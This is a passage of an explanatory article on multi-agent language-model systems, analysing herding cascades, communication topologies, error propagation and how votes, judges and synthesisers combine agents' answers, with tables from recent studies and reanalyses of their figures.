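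Cascades are usually right, but they limit how accurate a long chain can be. The first two agents are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they disagree, which leaves the odds even, and the process starts again with the next two. A cascade is therefore wrong with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or 15.5%. Later agents are right at most 84.5% of the time, however long the chain is, which is about the same as a vote among five independent agents. *Steering the Herd* (2025) describes a cascade as the point where the group stops learning from its members' private information. A developer can avoid this by having agents pass on their evidence, or by collecting their answers before they see each other's.

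Language models don't weigh evidence this neatly. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested how they behave in a long sequence, using the design of Music Lab, a well-known experiment on people. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, agents in one population had no information about the others. In 16 other populations, agents saw how many recommendations each song had already received, and in half of these the songs appeared in order of popularity.

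Small early leads tended to persist across the 13 models. For every model, when songs were listed in order of popularity, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted later ones better than the songs' appeal to independent agents did. Without the ordering, this was true of 12 models. In Music Lab, people's choices moved back towards the independent ranking over time in 15 of 16 populations. The models did not consistently do this, although those with higher scores on a general capability index strayed less from their independent choices.

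The comparison with humans is rough because people in Music Lab listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents only read lyrics. The task also has no correct answer. But the experiment shows that a late agent's choice can depend more on who happened to go first than on the lyrics it reads, which would be a serious fault in a chain of reviewers.

### Gains and losses by type of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of topologies on practical work in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested a single agent and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for 260 combinations. The teams were independent agents, agents under a coordinator, agents that all exchanged messages with one another, and a hybrid with a coordinator and some messages between peers. Each team had the same tools and the same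 total budget as the single agent, so each member had a smaller budget for its own reasoning.

The table gives average success rates in percent for five of the benchmarks, without the hybrid.

| Task | One agent | Independent | Coordinator | Full exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
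| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, a single agent scored 34%, independent agents 35% and a coordinated team 28%. The results for Terminal-Bench and software repair come from only 20 tasks per model, so small differences there are weak evidence.

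A plausible explanation for the two extremes is that only the financial tasks contain enough separate work for several agents. In those tasks, one agent can study regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third assesses operations, and the coordinator combines their findings. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and covered less material. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid, and crafting. A coordinated team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between agents used up the budget.

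We can learn little about voting from the independent teams' poor scores, because the aggregator joined their outputs together without comparing them or taking a majority. The other agents' answers therefore couldn't overrule one agent's error, as in the version of the debt example where nobody else checks A's figure.

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, and call this their most robust finding. It fits most of the table, and their rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on software repair and Terminal-Bench. But the statistical support is weaker than they suggest. The single agent's score is the term that passes both of their stricter checks, which means only that teams do well on the tasks where one agent does well. The term for diminishing returns, which the threshold depends on, passes neither.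 Full exchange also gained three points on the office tasks, even though one agent already scored 63%. The threshold is better treated as a reason to test a single agent first than as a rule.

### What "17 times the errors" means

Kim and colleagues report error amplification of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for full exchange, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for a coordinator, compared with 1 for a single agent. These figures can't be ratios of task failure rates, because the single agent fails on about 53% of tasks, and even a team that always failed would fail less than twice as often.

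The figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the agents' transcripts. Kim and colleagues report that failures in the final results increase by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply a factor of 1.18 for independent agents and between 0.98 and 1.03 for teams that communicate. The amplification factor by itself didn't significantly predict performance once their analysis accounted for other features of the teams. A coordinator that checks its workers' output may well keep errors from spreading, but these numbers don't show how many wrong answers it prevents.

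### The same agents with different connections

Kim and colleagues' teams differed in how they divided the work as well as in who read whom. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*. They kept the agents, questions and majority vote the same and changed only who read whose answers. The agents ran on four small open models with five prompt styles. In the chain arrangement, each agent read all the earlier answers. In the hub arrangement, one agent read everyone else's answers and the others read none.

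Huang, Li and colleagues compared each agent's answer in a connected group with its answer to the same question when it worked alone. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of right answers that became wrong in the group, then the percentage of wrong answers that became right.

| Questions | Hub | Chain | Full exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 6.3 / 15.9 | 7.1 / 35.1 | 5.4 / 39.6 |
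| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 23.1 / 6.0 | 31.7 / 9.5 | 25.6 / 11.1 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 17.1 / 12.7 | 21.5 / 21.8 | 19.2 / 20.2 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 6.0 / 24.9 | 6.1 / 54.5 | 5.9 / 54.7 |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 13.3 / 19.8 | 15.7 / 28.9 | 15.0 / 28.7 |

All but one of the agents in the hub column saw no peer's work, so nearly all of the changes in that column must be ordinary variation between two attempts. The column can therefore serve as a no-peer control, although Huang, Li and colleagues don't use it as one. On TruthfulQA, agents in the chain lost 31.7% of their right answers, but they would probably have lost 23.1% without seeing a peer's work.

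With that correction, the effect of reading peers depends strongly on the questions. In school maths, reading peers roughly doubled the corrections and added almost no losses. On questions that invite a common misconception, the chain added 8.6 points to the losses and only 3.5 to the corrections. A right answer in arithmetic is easy to check, but a popular falsehood may seem more plausible than the truth to every agent. Full exchange did less harm than the chain on four of the five benchmarks and about the same on the fifth.

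Averaged over the five benchmarks, individual accuracy rose by 4.7 points with full exchange, 3.6 with the chain and 0.1 with the hub. The accuracy of the final vote was fairly stable across topologies. Communication made the agents more alike, as it did in the debates discussed earlier. For two agents on different models, the correlation between their correctness was about 0.35 when they worked alone, 0.47 after full exchange and 0.53 in the chain. By the formula for correlated votes, even an unlimited number of agents would be equivalent to at most 2.8 independent votes if they worked alone and 1.9 in the chain.

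No topology was best for every question. Huang, Li and colleagues trained a system to estimate which topology's answer to trust for each question. It scored 67.2%, compared with 65.2% for the best fixed topology on each benchmark. The system must run all five topologies before choosing, so a fair baseline would use the same amount of compute to generate additional independent answers.

### How many peers should an agent read?

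Sparse exchange saves tokens, especially in larger groups. If each agent reads *m* peers instead of all of them, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula for token use becomes *KT* + (*T* − 1)*Kmr*. With ten agents, three rounds and answers as long as the prompt, a full exchange uses as many tokens as 120 independent answers, while a ring uses as many as 50.

The evidence that sparse exchange is as accurate as full exchange is encouraging but scattered. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) cites work in which sparse debates matched or beat full exchange at lower cost, and other work in which a moderately sparse network slowed the spread of errors while letting useful information through. Several research groups have since built systems that learn which agents to connect. The paper examines whether such systems are necessary, and reports that giving each agent a random set of distinct peers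 already improves cost-efficiency.

In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026), seven agents judged 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had already rated true or false. Each agent saw the responses of two to six others. In most conditions, a formula combined the agents' answers and stated confidence into their next answers, so those results partly reflect the formula. In a simpler condition, the agents read the others' text and answered again.

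| Model | Accuracy: 2 neighbours → 6 | Rounds to agreement: 2 neighbours → 6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69% → 74% | 7.4 → 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 71% → 76% | 6.9 → 5.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70% → 75% | 6.7 → 5.1 |

Han and colleagues warn that dense networks raise the risk of "wrong-but-sure" cascades, in which all the agents settle on a wrong answer with high confidence. Faster agreement leaves agents less time to notice an error, but accuracy in this condition rose slightly with the number of neighbours. Token use hardly changed because the denser groups finished sooner. The standard errors could be as large as nine points, so the experiment can't establish whether dense or sparse networks are more accurate.

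A simple model shows why an intermediate number of links might work best. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) uses ideas from the study of epidemics to analyse when a network can work reliably without letting errors spread. In its most basic version, if *m* agents read a claim and each adopts it with probability *q*, the claim gains *mq* new supporters on average and tends to die out if *mq* is below 1. Suppose agents adopt false claims 20% of the time and true ones 40% of the time. False claims die out if each agent has fewer than five readers, and true ones spread if each has at least three, so three or four readers would work best. If agents adopt true and false claims equally often, no number of links will favour the true ones.

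### Faulty agents and corrupted messages

Studies that deliberately introduce faults seem to disagree about which structure is safest, but two found advantages in a hierarchy, in which higher agents direct and review lower ones. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted mistakes into agents' responses. The hierarchy lost 5.5% of its performance, while two other structures lost 10.5% and 23.7%. *ResMAS* (2026) found a hierarchy more resilient than a structure built around a single central agent when both had the same number of agents and links. Resilience generally rose with more agents or more links.

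In *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), which corrupted the messages between agents, a hierarchy completed only 3.2% of tasks and a chain 3.3%, while a flat structure completed 53.0%. The flat structure did better because it had a second route that delivered the same evidence directly to the later agents, whereas the hierarchy and the chain had only one route.

These results are compatible if the outcome depends on whether some agent can compare a damaged message with an undamaged one. Whatever its rank, a supervisor can make this comparison only if it has information beyond the damaged message, such as the original task against which to check a worker's mistake. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit by sending the final agent the original documents as well as the summaries.

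The second route mainly prevented failures that the system would have detected anyway. It didn't help with silent failures, the undetected and most dangerous kind. The flat structure failed in 32.1% of these runs, while the chain and the hierarchy failed in about 95%. But 51.6% of the flat structure's failures were silent, compared with 18.6% for the chain and 18.1% for the hierarchy. Multiplying the two rates gives silent failures in roughly 17% of runs for all three structures.

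### A coordinated search for software flaws

Communication can also help agents decide where to look. In the report that included the hidden-profile test, Anthropic describes giving 45 agents a shared forum and instructing them all to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. Both methods used the model Claude Mythos Preview.

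| | Coordinated swarm | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per vulnerability | about 102,000 | about 310,000 |
| Where the agents searched | Anywhere in the projects | Assigned core directories |

The swarm found nearly 13 times as many vulnerabilities as the independent agents, using about four times the tokens. But roughly half of its findings were outside the core directories, where the independent agents had been told to focus. Within those directories, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability. The swarm's advantage may therefore come mostly from its freedom to search easier places. Anthropic doesn't report the right baseline, which would be independent agents with the same freedom and 27 million tokens.

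The independent agents' cheaper search found 21 vulnerabilities, including nine that the swarm had missed, which brought the combined total to 275. The swarm's agents built tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw, which isolated agents couldn't have arranged among themselves.

Poor coordination does little harm in this task, because an agent that misses one flaw doesn't spoil another agent's work. When Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game together, the share of proposed code changes that reached the final program fell as the swarms grew, steeply for the older models. Assigning roles, or putting one agent in charge as chief executive, made little difference, and all the games were bad. In another software-building experiment, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents, though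 total use rose with every agent added. Token use measures how efficiently the agents worked, not how good the software was.

### Groups of hundreds or thousands

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used the naming game to study what happens in large groups when all the agents share a slight preference. Two agents picked at random each choose one of two words, gaining points if they match and losing points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. To simulate large groups with less computation, Flint and colleagues measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, then drew choices from those probabilities.

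Group size changed which option the agents settled on. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" had almost no initial preference, but the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 59.9% with three agents to 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100, and practically 100% with 1,000. A few lucky early matches can decide the result in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so any slight bias in how agents respond to their histories determines the result. That bias may not match the agents' initial preference. Llama-3.1 agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

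The naming game shows why a large group's consistent answer is poor evidence that the answer is right. It can't show that large groups reason badly, because neither word is correct. But if agents lean towards a mistake, adding more of them can make the group almost certain to make it, as happens with Condorcet's voters when each is right 40% of the time. A test with five agents may also fail to predict what 500 will do.

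A study by De Marzo and colleagues in *Science Advances* seems to find the opposite effect of size. As Öz (2026) reports in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, agents from ten models each started with one of two meaningless options. One agent at a time saw all the others' choices and chose again, with no memory and no reward for agreeing. With most models, the agents moved towards the majority until everyone agreed, but only up to a certain group size. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 or more for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest size tested.

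The two experiments differ in topology. De Marzo's agents saw the whole group at once, while Flint's met one partner at a time and earned points for matching. Flint and colleagues note this difference when they discuss earlier evidence of a size limit. De Marzo told Öz that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can cooperate on complex tasks. De Marzo's agents had no evidence to weigh, so the study measures how strongly a majority attracts them when they have no reason to resist, not how they would respond to a majority that was wrong.

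### When a slight lean becomes a consensus

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts a model from the physics of magnets to predict when a group will lock in. Let *m* be the group's average opinion on a two-option question, from −1 if everyone chooses one option to +1 if everyone chooses the other. In a large group where everyone sees everyone, the next round's average is

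*m*<sub>next</sub> = tanh[β(*Jm* + *h*)].

Here *J* is the strength of conformity, *h* is the agents' own lean towards one option, and β is high when their choices involve little randomness. Tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1 and hardly changes inputs near zero.

Suppose the agents have no lean of their own, and 55% happen to choose the first option, so *m* is 0.1. If β*J* is 0.5, each round roughly halves the imbalance, and after two rounds the split is about 51 to 49. If β*J* is 2, each round at first nearly doubles the imbalance, and after five rounds about 97% of the agents choose the first option. The threshold between these two behaviours is β*J* = 1. Above it, even a tiny lean *h* can decide which way the whole group goes. In groups of three to ten agents, chance makes the change from one behaviour to the other gradual.

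The formula does not depend on whether the favoured option is right, so strong conformity will spread the correct answer if the agents lean towards it. Like the urn model of debate, this model leaves out the quality of arguments, so it describes groups that respond more to each other's choices than to each other's reasons.

In one of Okawa's experiments, six agents compared pairs of responses written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with human ratings standing in for the right answers. At sampling temperatures below about 0.5, which make a model's choices less random, GPT-3.5 agents quickly agreed in favour of GPT-3.5's responses, and their accuracy fell. Ten agents choosing investments showed a similar pattern, concentrating their portfolios on American shares and earning lower returns. At higher temperatures, the groups resisted their initial bias better.

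Raising the temperature also makes the agents' first answers more varied, so the benefit may come partly from that variety and not only from weaker conformity. Okawa found that mixing different kinds of agents also made lock-in less abrupt. Mixing agents doesn't require making any agent's answers more random, which could introduce errors on a task with a single correct answer.

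## Combining answers by vote, judge or synthesiser

A poor aggregation rule can discard a correct answer that some agents still give after discussion, however the agents communicate. But a synthesiser can also reach a correct answer that no agent gave.

### Five answers, five rules

Suppose a company orders 12 desks at $500 each, plus delivery at $40 per desk. The supplier takes 10% off the desks but not the delivery. The desks come to $5,400 and delivery to $480, so the correct total is $5,880. Five agents calculate the total separately, and all of them get it wrong.

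| Agent | Total | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | $5,832 | Each takes 10% off delivery as well |
| D | $5,440 | Charges for one delivery instead of 12 |
| E | $5,780 | Uses the right method but adds $5,400 and $480 wrongly |

Five common rules each produce a different result.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Returns the answer that most agents gave | $5,832 |
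| Weighted vote | Counts reliable agents' votes more heavily | $5,440 |
| Required consensus | Returns an answer only if two thirds of the agents agree on it | No answer yet |
| Judge | Reads the reasoning and picks one of the answers | $5,780 |
| Synthesiser | Reads the reasoning and writes a new answer | $5,880 |

The weighted result assumes that D is right 80% of the time on invoices and the others 60%. The best weight for an agent with accuracy *p* is ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] when the agents are independent and the question has two options. D's vote counts 1.39 and the others count 0.41 each, so A, B and C together have 1.22. This formula gives too little weight to agreement on questions with many possible wrong answers, because independent mistakes rarely coincide. It gives too much when agents make the same mistake for the same reason, as A, B and C did.

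If the system requires consensus, the agents have to discuss the question again, or a person has to take over. Another round might expose the mistake, but it might also lead D and E to adopt the answer the other three share.

The judge picks E's answer because only E used the right method. Even a judge that redid the addition could only choose from the totals it was given. The synthesiser can take the discounted price from D and the delivery charge from A.

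The example is built to favour the synthesiser. If E had added correctly, a judge could have returned the right total, but a synthesiser might have rejected it because three agents agreed on a different one.

### Voting or consensus

Researchers changed only the decision rule in a debate and found that the better rule depended on the task. Voting rules improved results by 13.2% on reasoning tasks, while consensus rules improved them by 2.8% on knowledge tasks. This may be because several agents can calculate the right answer in different ways, whereas a factual claim benefits more from another agent checking it.

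The gain from consensus is small, and discussing a question until enough agents agree gives them more time to conform. The same researchers tried two methods of keeping the agents' answers more varied, which improved results by about 3.3% and 7.4%. The second gain is larger than the gain from choosing consensus for knowledge tasks, so keeping the first answers varied may matter as much as the rule that combines them. This is also consistent with Choi and colleagues' finding that a vote on first answers usually did as well as a full debate.

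### The limit on picking an existing answer

Votes and judges return an answer that some agent gave, so they fail whenever every agent is wrong. If this happens on a share β of questions, no vote or judge can be right on more than 1 − β of them. Chen (2026) measured β for large pools of models from many companies in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*

| Questions | Models | All models wrong | Best single model | Highest possible by picking an answer |
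|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 67 | 5.2% | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 7.9% | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice (GPQA Diamond) | 52 | 0% | 84.6% | 100% |

The first two estimates of β are based on only 17 and 5 questions that every model got wrong. The best model still scores about 10 points below the limit these estimates imply, so the main difficulty on these tests is recognizing the right answer when at least one model has given it.

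The 100% in the last row is misleading. With 52 models and a few options per question, some model will usually pick the right letter by luck, and a judge cannot tell a lucky guess from knowledge. When Chen repeated 79 of the science questions without the options, all the models failed on 10 of them (12.7%). With the options, no question in this set was missed by every model.

Chen also tested four routers, programs that read only the question and then choose which model's answer to use. They captured almost none of the available gain, and one chose the best model every time. A judge has more information because it reads the answers and can check them.

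*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* describes AgentAuditor, a judge that uses this advantage. It finds the points where the agents' reasoning diverges and decides which branch has better support, which is often easier than solving the whole problem. In the desks example, it would have to decide whether the discount covers delivery and how many deliveries the company pays for. AgentAuditor did better than majority voting and often identified correct minority answers. Its training penalized popular wrong answers and rewarded correct minority ones. This might also make it too quick to reject a majority, so a test needs to include plenty of questions that the majority gets right.

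### Why pairwise correlation isn't enough

Developers often judge a group of models by measuring how similar each pair's errors are and averaging over all pairs. Chen shows that this average can't determine β for three or more models. For example, in three very different groups of three agents, each agent is wrong half the time and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of exactly 0.

| How the errors combine | All three wrong | Majority right |
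|---|---|---|
| The number of wrong agents is always 0 or 2 | 0% | 25% |
| All three agents are independent | 12.5% | 50% |
| The number of wrong agents is always 1 or 3 | 25% | 75% |

The group that most often fails completely also has the most accurate majority vote. A developer therefore has to measure both the rate of complete failure and the accuracy of the vote directly, using questions with known answers.

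On MATH-500, Chen used pairwise correlations to estimate that all 67 models would fail together on about 2% of questions, less than half the actual rate. The gap grew as more models were added to the pool. Nearly all the models seem to fail on some problems for a common reason, which pairwise correlations don't fully capture.

### Do different model families make different mistakes?

Mixing models from different companies, a common remedy for shared errors, removes only some of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

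After allowing for their accuracy and other features, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 points more often on the first leaderboard and 6.6 points more often on the second. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. Part of the agreement may come from the questions. A tempting wrong option attracts many models, and it would mislead a real system too. An incorrect answer key marks models wrong together when they are right, which makes them look more alike than they are.

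Chen's figures also show only a small difference between combining models from different companies and using models from one company. On a set of easier benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.528 within model families and 0.459 between them. By the formula for correlated votes, the lower correlation raises the limit from 1.9 to 2.2 independent votes. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the correlations were 0.402 and 0.380, so the limit rises only from 2.5 to 2.6.

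*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much such correlations reduce the number of independent votes in a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes, calculated as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391). Five of the judges were already equivalent to 1.96 independent votes.

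The nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best member. When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

More elaborate voting didn't solve the problem. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and estimating each judge's typical mistakes from the pattern of votes. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. Weighting can reduce a poor judge's influence, but it can't help much when the good judges make the same mistake.

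Kohli treated the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore be defensible readings. However, on a separate task, where the models chose the better of two responses, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.0 independent votes, so ambiguous sentences are unlikely to explain the whole result.

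### When mixing models helps

Mixing different models looks better when compared with using several copies of one model. Chen compared repeated answers from one strong model with answers from different models of similar accuracy. The correlation was 0.80 for the repeated answers and 0.42 for the different models. With three answers in each group, the mixed group scored an average of 2.7 points higher. Its 2.0-point advantage on MATH-500 could have been due to chance.

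Similar accuracy among the models is an important condition for majority voting. Chen also formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models of varying strength. On average, a majority vote scored 10 points below the group's best member on the hard questions and 2 points below on the easier ones. The weaker models gave different answers, but they often outvoted the one model that was right.

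A synthesiser can also lose more from a group's weak members than it gains from their variety. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* compares merging answers from different models with merging several answers from the best one. Using only the best model gave a 6.6% improvement over mixing models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow open-ended instructions.

The opposite happens with numerical estimates. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate the weights of people and small objects, and the prices of products, from photographs. In one example, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third guessed too high. Across the tasks, the median of the three models' answers was more accurate than 68% of individual guesses. Making a single model's answers more random gave no significant benefit, probably because its guesses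 still erred in the same direction.

The aggregation rule also affects how much a team benefits from variety. In an experiment on 42 tasks, a mixed team did far better than a uniform one when a judge picked the best answer, but no better under a majority vote. A judge can pick a good answer that only one agent gave, while a majority vote always rejects it. This requires a judge that can tell good answers from bad ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, partly because judges accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

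### A planted error and a synthesiser

In *The Inverse-Wisdom Law*, Shehata and Li (2026) studied whether a synthesiser would accept an auditor's correction. They gave the first of three agents a wrong identifier to include in its answer. The second agent, the auditor, reviewed that answer. The third, the synthesiser, read the problem and both messages, then wrote the final answer. Shehata and Li tested 12 arrangements of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on three benchmarks, in 12,804 runs.

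The planted error can reach the final answer in two ways. Either the auditor corrects it and the synthesiser keeps it anyway, or the auditor misses it and the synthesiser repeats it. Let *B* be the probability that the auditor corrects the error. Let τ be the probability that the synthesiser keeps the error after a correction, and σ the probability that it keeps the error when there was none. By the law of total probability, the error survives with probability

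μ = τ*B* + σ(1 − *B*).

For example, suppose the auditor corrects 90% of errors, and the synthesiser keeps 20% of the errors the auditor corrected and 95% of those it missed. An error then survives in 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 27.5%, of runs. Improving the auditor can't bring this below 20%, because the synthesiser would still ignore 20% of the corrections.

The choice of synthesiser strongly affected whether a planted error survived. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, Gemini gave the planted error and a Claude auditor corrected it in at least 98% of runs. The error survived in 91.7% of runs when Gemini wrote the final answer and in 23.9% when Claude did. On Multi-Challenge, a set of long conversations, one pair of GPT-5.4 agents provided a correction every time, but a Gemini synthesiser still kept the error in 60.9% of runs.

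### Checking the theory against its own table

Shehata and Li's formula is correct, but they put the wrong rates into it. In every row of their results, τ and σ add up to the total error, apart from rounding. For example, with three GPT-5.4 agents on SWE-bench, the two rates are 38.2% and 46.0%, and the error survived in 84.2% of runs.

Conditional probabilities wouldn't normally add up like this, so the published figures must be joint rates, meaning shares of all runs. The first is the share in which the auditor corrected the error but it survived, and the second is the share in which the auditor missed the error and it survived. Dividing the first by *B* and the second by 1 − *B* gives the conditional rates that the formula needs.

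With the joint rates, the formula multiplies by *B* and 1 − *B* a second time, so the predicted error is too low. Shehata and Li explain the shortfall with an "attention latch factor", the observed error divided by the predicted one. They interpret values near 2 as a sign that two agents have begun to fail as a single unit. But when the auditor is right about half the time, the extra multiplication roughly halves the prediction, so the factor is about 2 regardless of how the synthesiser behaves. The factor was 2.00 for three Gemini agents on Multi-Challenge, where *B* was 51.5%, and for three GPT-5.4 agents on SWE-bench, where *B* was 49.4%. With the conditional rates, the formula gives the observed error exactly, so the factor is 1 in every row.

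The correction also changes the main finding about GPT-5.4. Shehata and Li report that its "sycophantic weight", σ, rose from 7.5% to 46.0% as tasks became harder. The table gives the recalculated rates, in percent, for three GPT-5.4 agents.

| Benchmark | Auditor missed the error | Published σ | Error kept when the auditor missed it | Error kept when the auditor corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
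| Multi-Challenge | 7.9 | 7.5 | 94.9 | 27.0 |
| GAIA | 13.0 | 12.3 | 94.6 | 12.2 |
| SWE-bench | 50.6 | 46.0 | 90.9 | 77.3 |

GPT-5.4 almost always repeated errors that the auditor had missed, though slightly less often on SWE-bench. The published rate rose on SWE-bench because the auditor missed many more errors there. On SWE-bench, the synthesiser kept 77.3% of the errors that the auditor had corrected, compared with 27.0% or less on the other benchmarks (last column). This change is more worrying, and the joint rates only partly show it.

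These rates depend on a rough scoring method. Shehata and Li searched the auditor's text for keywords to decide whether it had corrected the error. They counted the error as surviving if the planted identifier appeared in the final answer, excluding answers that rejected it. If the keywords sometimes matched vague criticism, the synthesiser may have ignored fewer real corrections than the table suggests.

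### Does a synthesiser protect its own family?

Shehata and Li conclude that some models defend errors from their own family, so the synthesiser should come from a different family than the agent that made the error. Their most striking comparison, 91.7% against 23.9%, can't establish this because it changes the synthesiser from Gemini to Claude, and Gemini may be a weaker synthesiser whichever family made the error.

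A better comparison keeps the auditor and synthesiser the same and changes only which model gives the planted error. The table shows how often, in percent, the error survived in two such comparisons.

| First agent | Auditor | Synthesiser | GAIA | Multi-Challenge | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Gemini | 94.0 | 100.0 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Gemini | 77.1 | 85.0 | 67.8 |
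| Gemini | Gemini | Claude | 86.7 | 88.3 | 54.2 |
| Claude | Gemini | Claude | 33.2 | 28.2 | 39.6 |

The first pair supports the family explanation, because a Gemini synthesiser kept more errors from Gemini than from GPT-5.4. The second pair contradicts it, because Claude kept Gemini's error in 86.7% of GAIA runs but its own family's in only 33.2%, with the same kind of auditor in between.

Gemini may have presented the planted error more convincingly, whichever model read it, which would explain the results for both pairs. The auditor evidently mattered too, since Claude kept only 23.9% of Gemini's errors on GAIA when the auditor was also Claude. Shehata and Li could test this explanation by having different synthesisers read the same error and correction. Until then, their results support testing several models as the synthesiser, but not choosing one by family alone.

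The results also can't support the claim in the paper's title, that adding agents makes errors more stable in some groups, because every run had exactly three agents. Shehata and Li extend their findings to larger groups with a mathematical argument that uses the latch factor at each step, so it fails once the factor is 1. In their worst case, three Gemini agents on Multi-Challenge, the error already survived every time, so a fourth agent couldn't have made the result worse.

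### Recovering an answer that no agent gave

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, report much better results from a synthesiser that reads the agents' complete reasoning traces instead of only their answers. It sometimes finds the right answer when all the agents agreed on a wrong one. They found that it changed wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse.

This is possible because traces that end in the same wrong answer can contain different correct steps. A vote uses only the final answers, so those steps are lost. In the desk example, the synthesiser needed D's treatment of the discount and A's treatment of delivery, although both totals were wrong.

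Fadnavis and colleagues produce varied reasoning traces by giving one model several rewordings of the same question. The rewordings didn't reduce the correlation between errors, so they didn't help a majority vote, but they gave the synthesiser more steps to choose from. This single-model system did better than groups of different models on science, competition maths and programming. One group of agents can therefore be more useful to a synthesiser than another, even if the answers in both groups are equally correlated.

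Other systems also build new answers rather than only picking an existing one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *CoT-based Synthesizer*, trained a model to build a better answer from several candidates, even when all of them have flaws. *Beyond Self-Checking* combines valid pieces of wrong answers from nine models. On 1,369 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic problems, it scored 52.15%, 7.41 points above the best single model. Most of that gain came from choosing among the existing answers by confidence, while building new answers added 2.92 points, or about 40 questions.

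A synthesiser can also make answers worse. In the experiment on 42 tasks, picking one answer beat merging several on every task, and the merged answers lost to a single model's answers more than 80% of the time. Merging can dilute a good answer with parts of weaker ones, especially in writing tasks, where there may be no single mistake to find and correct.

Whether a synthesiser helps overall depends on how many answers were already right, as it does when agents change their answers in a debate. Suppose a synthesiser corrects 15% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right ones wrong. Accuracy then rises by 5 points if the vote is right half the time, but falls by 1 point if the vote is right 80% of the time. Fadnavis and colleagues add a step called anchored refinement to protect correct majority answers, which makes more sense the more accurate the majority is.

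### Why the two experiments disagree

Shehata and Li found synthesisers that kept an error even after a correction, while Fadnavis and colleagues found one that corrected errors all the agents agreed on. The two designs differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | *The Inverse-Wisdom Law* | *Beyond Consensus* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | The experimenters planted it | The agents made it themselves |
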